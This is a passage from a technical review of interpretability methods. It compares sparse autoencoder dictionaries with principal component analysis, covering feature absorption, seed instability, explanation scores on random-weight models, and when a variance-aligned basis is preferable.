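Peng and colleagues argue that such tests miss the main use of a sparse dictionary, which is to find concepts that nobody has specified. This defence is reasonable, and Graziani and colleagues gave the same reason for computing directions from activations. But it means that sparse dictionaries should be compared with other methods that work without labels, and PCA is a weak one. Barez and colleagues cite 2026 work by Liu and Han in which independent component analysis performed about as well as sparse autoencoders, once the implementation suited the scale and statistics of neural activations. They also cite small-scale tests in which a form of matrix factorisation was competitive.

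If classical independent component analysis, with at most d directions, can match a much larger dictionary, then PCA probably falls short mainly because it chooses directions by variance and keeps them at right angles, and less because it has too few of them. The small dictionaries in Cunningham and colleagues' experiment also support this. The evidence against principal components as units of meaning is therefore stronger than the evidence that an analyst needs tens of thousands of directions.

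Automated explanation scores can also be high when the network has learned nothing. Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on the language model Pythia-1B and on a copy with its initial random weights. The features from the trained model were only slightly easier to explain, and both sets scored well above residual coordinates. A random network's activations still depend on the words it receives, so a feature that responds to one word is easy to explain. Sparse probing, by contrast, gave much better results for the trained model. A good explanation score therefore provides some information about the inputs, but little about what the network learned in training.

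Sparsity can also favour the wrong features. Suppose a model represents "mammal" and "pig" along perpendicular directions, and a text about pigs activates both with a strength of 1. Separate entries for the two need a total strength of 2, while a single entry halfway between them needs only 1.41. Training for sparsity therefore favours learning a combined pig entry and leaving the mammal entry inactive for pigs, which is known as feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words beginning with S might respond to 95 percent of them and miss an arbitrary 5 percent. Absorption got worse with larger dictionaries in every type of autoencoder they tested, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general and specific features at several levels.

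PCA also merges concepts that occur together, but an analyst can see the correlation in the covariance matrix. An absorbed feature is harder to notice because the examples that activate it all seem to fit one concept.

The features in a sparse dictionary also depend on the starting weights used in training. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features remain the same when only those weights change. Common, clear features tend to return, while rare ones vary. PCA doesn't have this problem when the data stay the same, although its axes can still be arbitrary, as in the three-feature example.

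There may be no single correct dictionary. When Cunningham and colleagues varied α, the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy changed smoothly, and no setting was clearly right. They take this as some evidence against a unique decomposition, but say that confirming it would require many more experiments.

### When a variance-aligned basis is enough

A variance-aligned basis is better than a sparse dictionary for studying a layer's activations as a whole. For a given number of directions, it reconstructs the activations with the least squared error. It also suits counting the dimensions a layer uses, comparing layers and finding outlying inputs, because these tasks depend on the covariance matrix and do not require interpretable axes.

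It also makes removal simpler, because projection ablation changes nothing else in the activation vector. With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher must decide what to do with the part of the vector that the dictionary did not reconstruct. Karvonen and colleagues add this part back after the intervention in some tests but leave it out in another, where including it frequently lowered the score by about 0.02.

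A basis of principal components also has an advantage on small datasets. For a layer of 2,048 channels, a dictionary four times as wide would have 8,192 directions. If each of the roughly 12,800 images in Graziani and colleagues' workshop paper activated 32 of them, there would be an average of 50 images for learning the 2,048 values of each direction, and far fewer for rare features. Karvonen and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders on 500 million tokens. The leading principal components can be reliable with far less data if their variances are well separated.

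If a model represents position as a circle, PCA can keep the circle in one plane. A sparsity penalty favours having a dictionary entry aligned with each point on the circle, so a larger dictionary tends to divide the circle into shorter arcs. An analyst could then see dozens of separate "position" features and miss that they form a ring.

Principal components are mainly useful as a baseline when the goal is to name many separate concepts in a language model. Barez and colleagues recommend them as a baseline and for small-scale work, sparse autoencoders for open-ended discovery, and supervised methods when the concept is already known. The baseline takes so little compute that it can be run every time. If an analyst learns no more from a sparse feature than from the nearest principal component, that feature hasn't justified training the dictionary.
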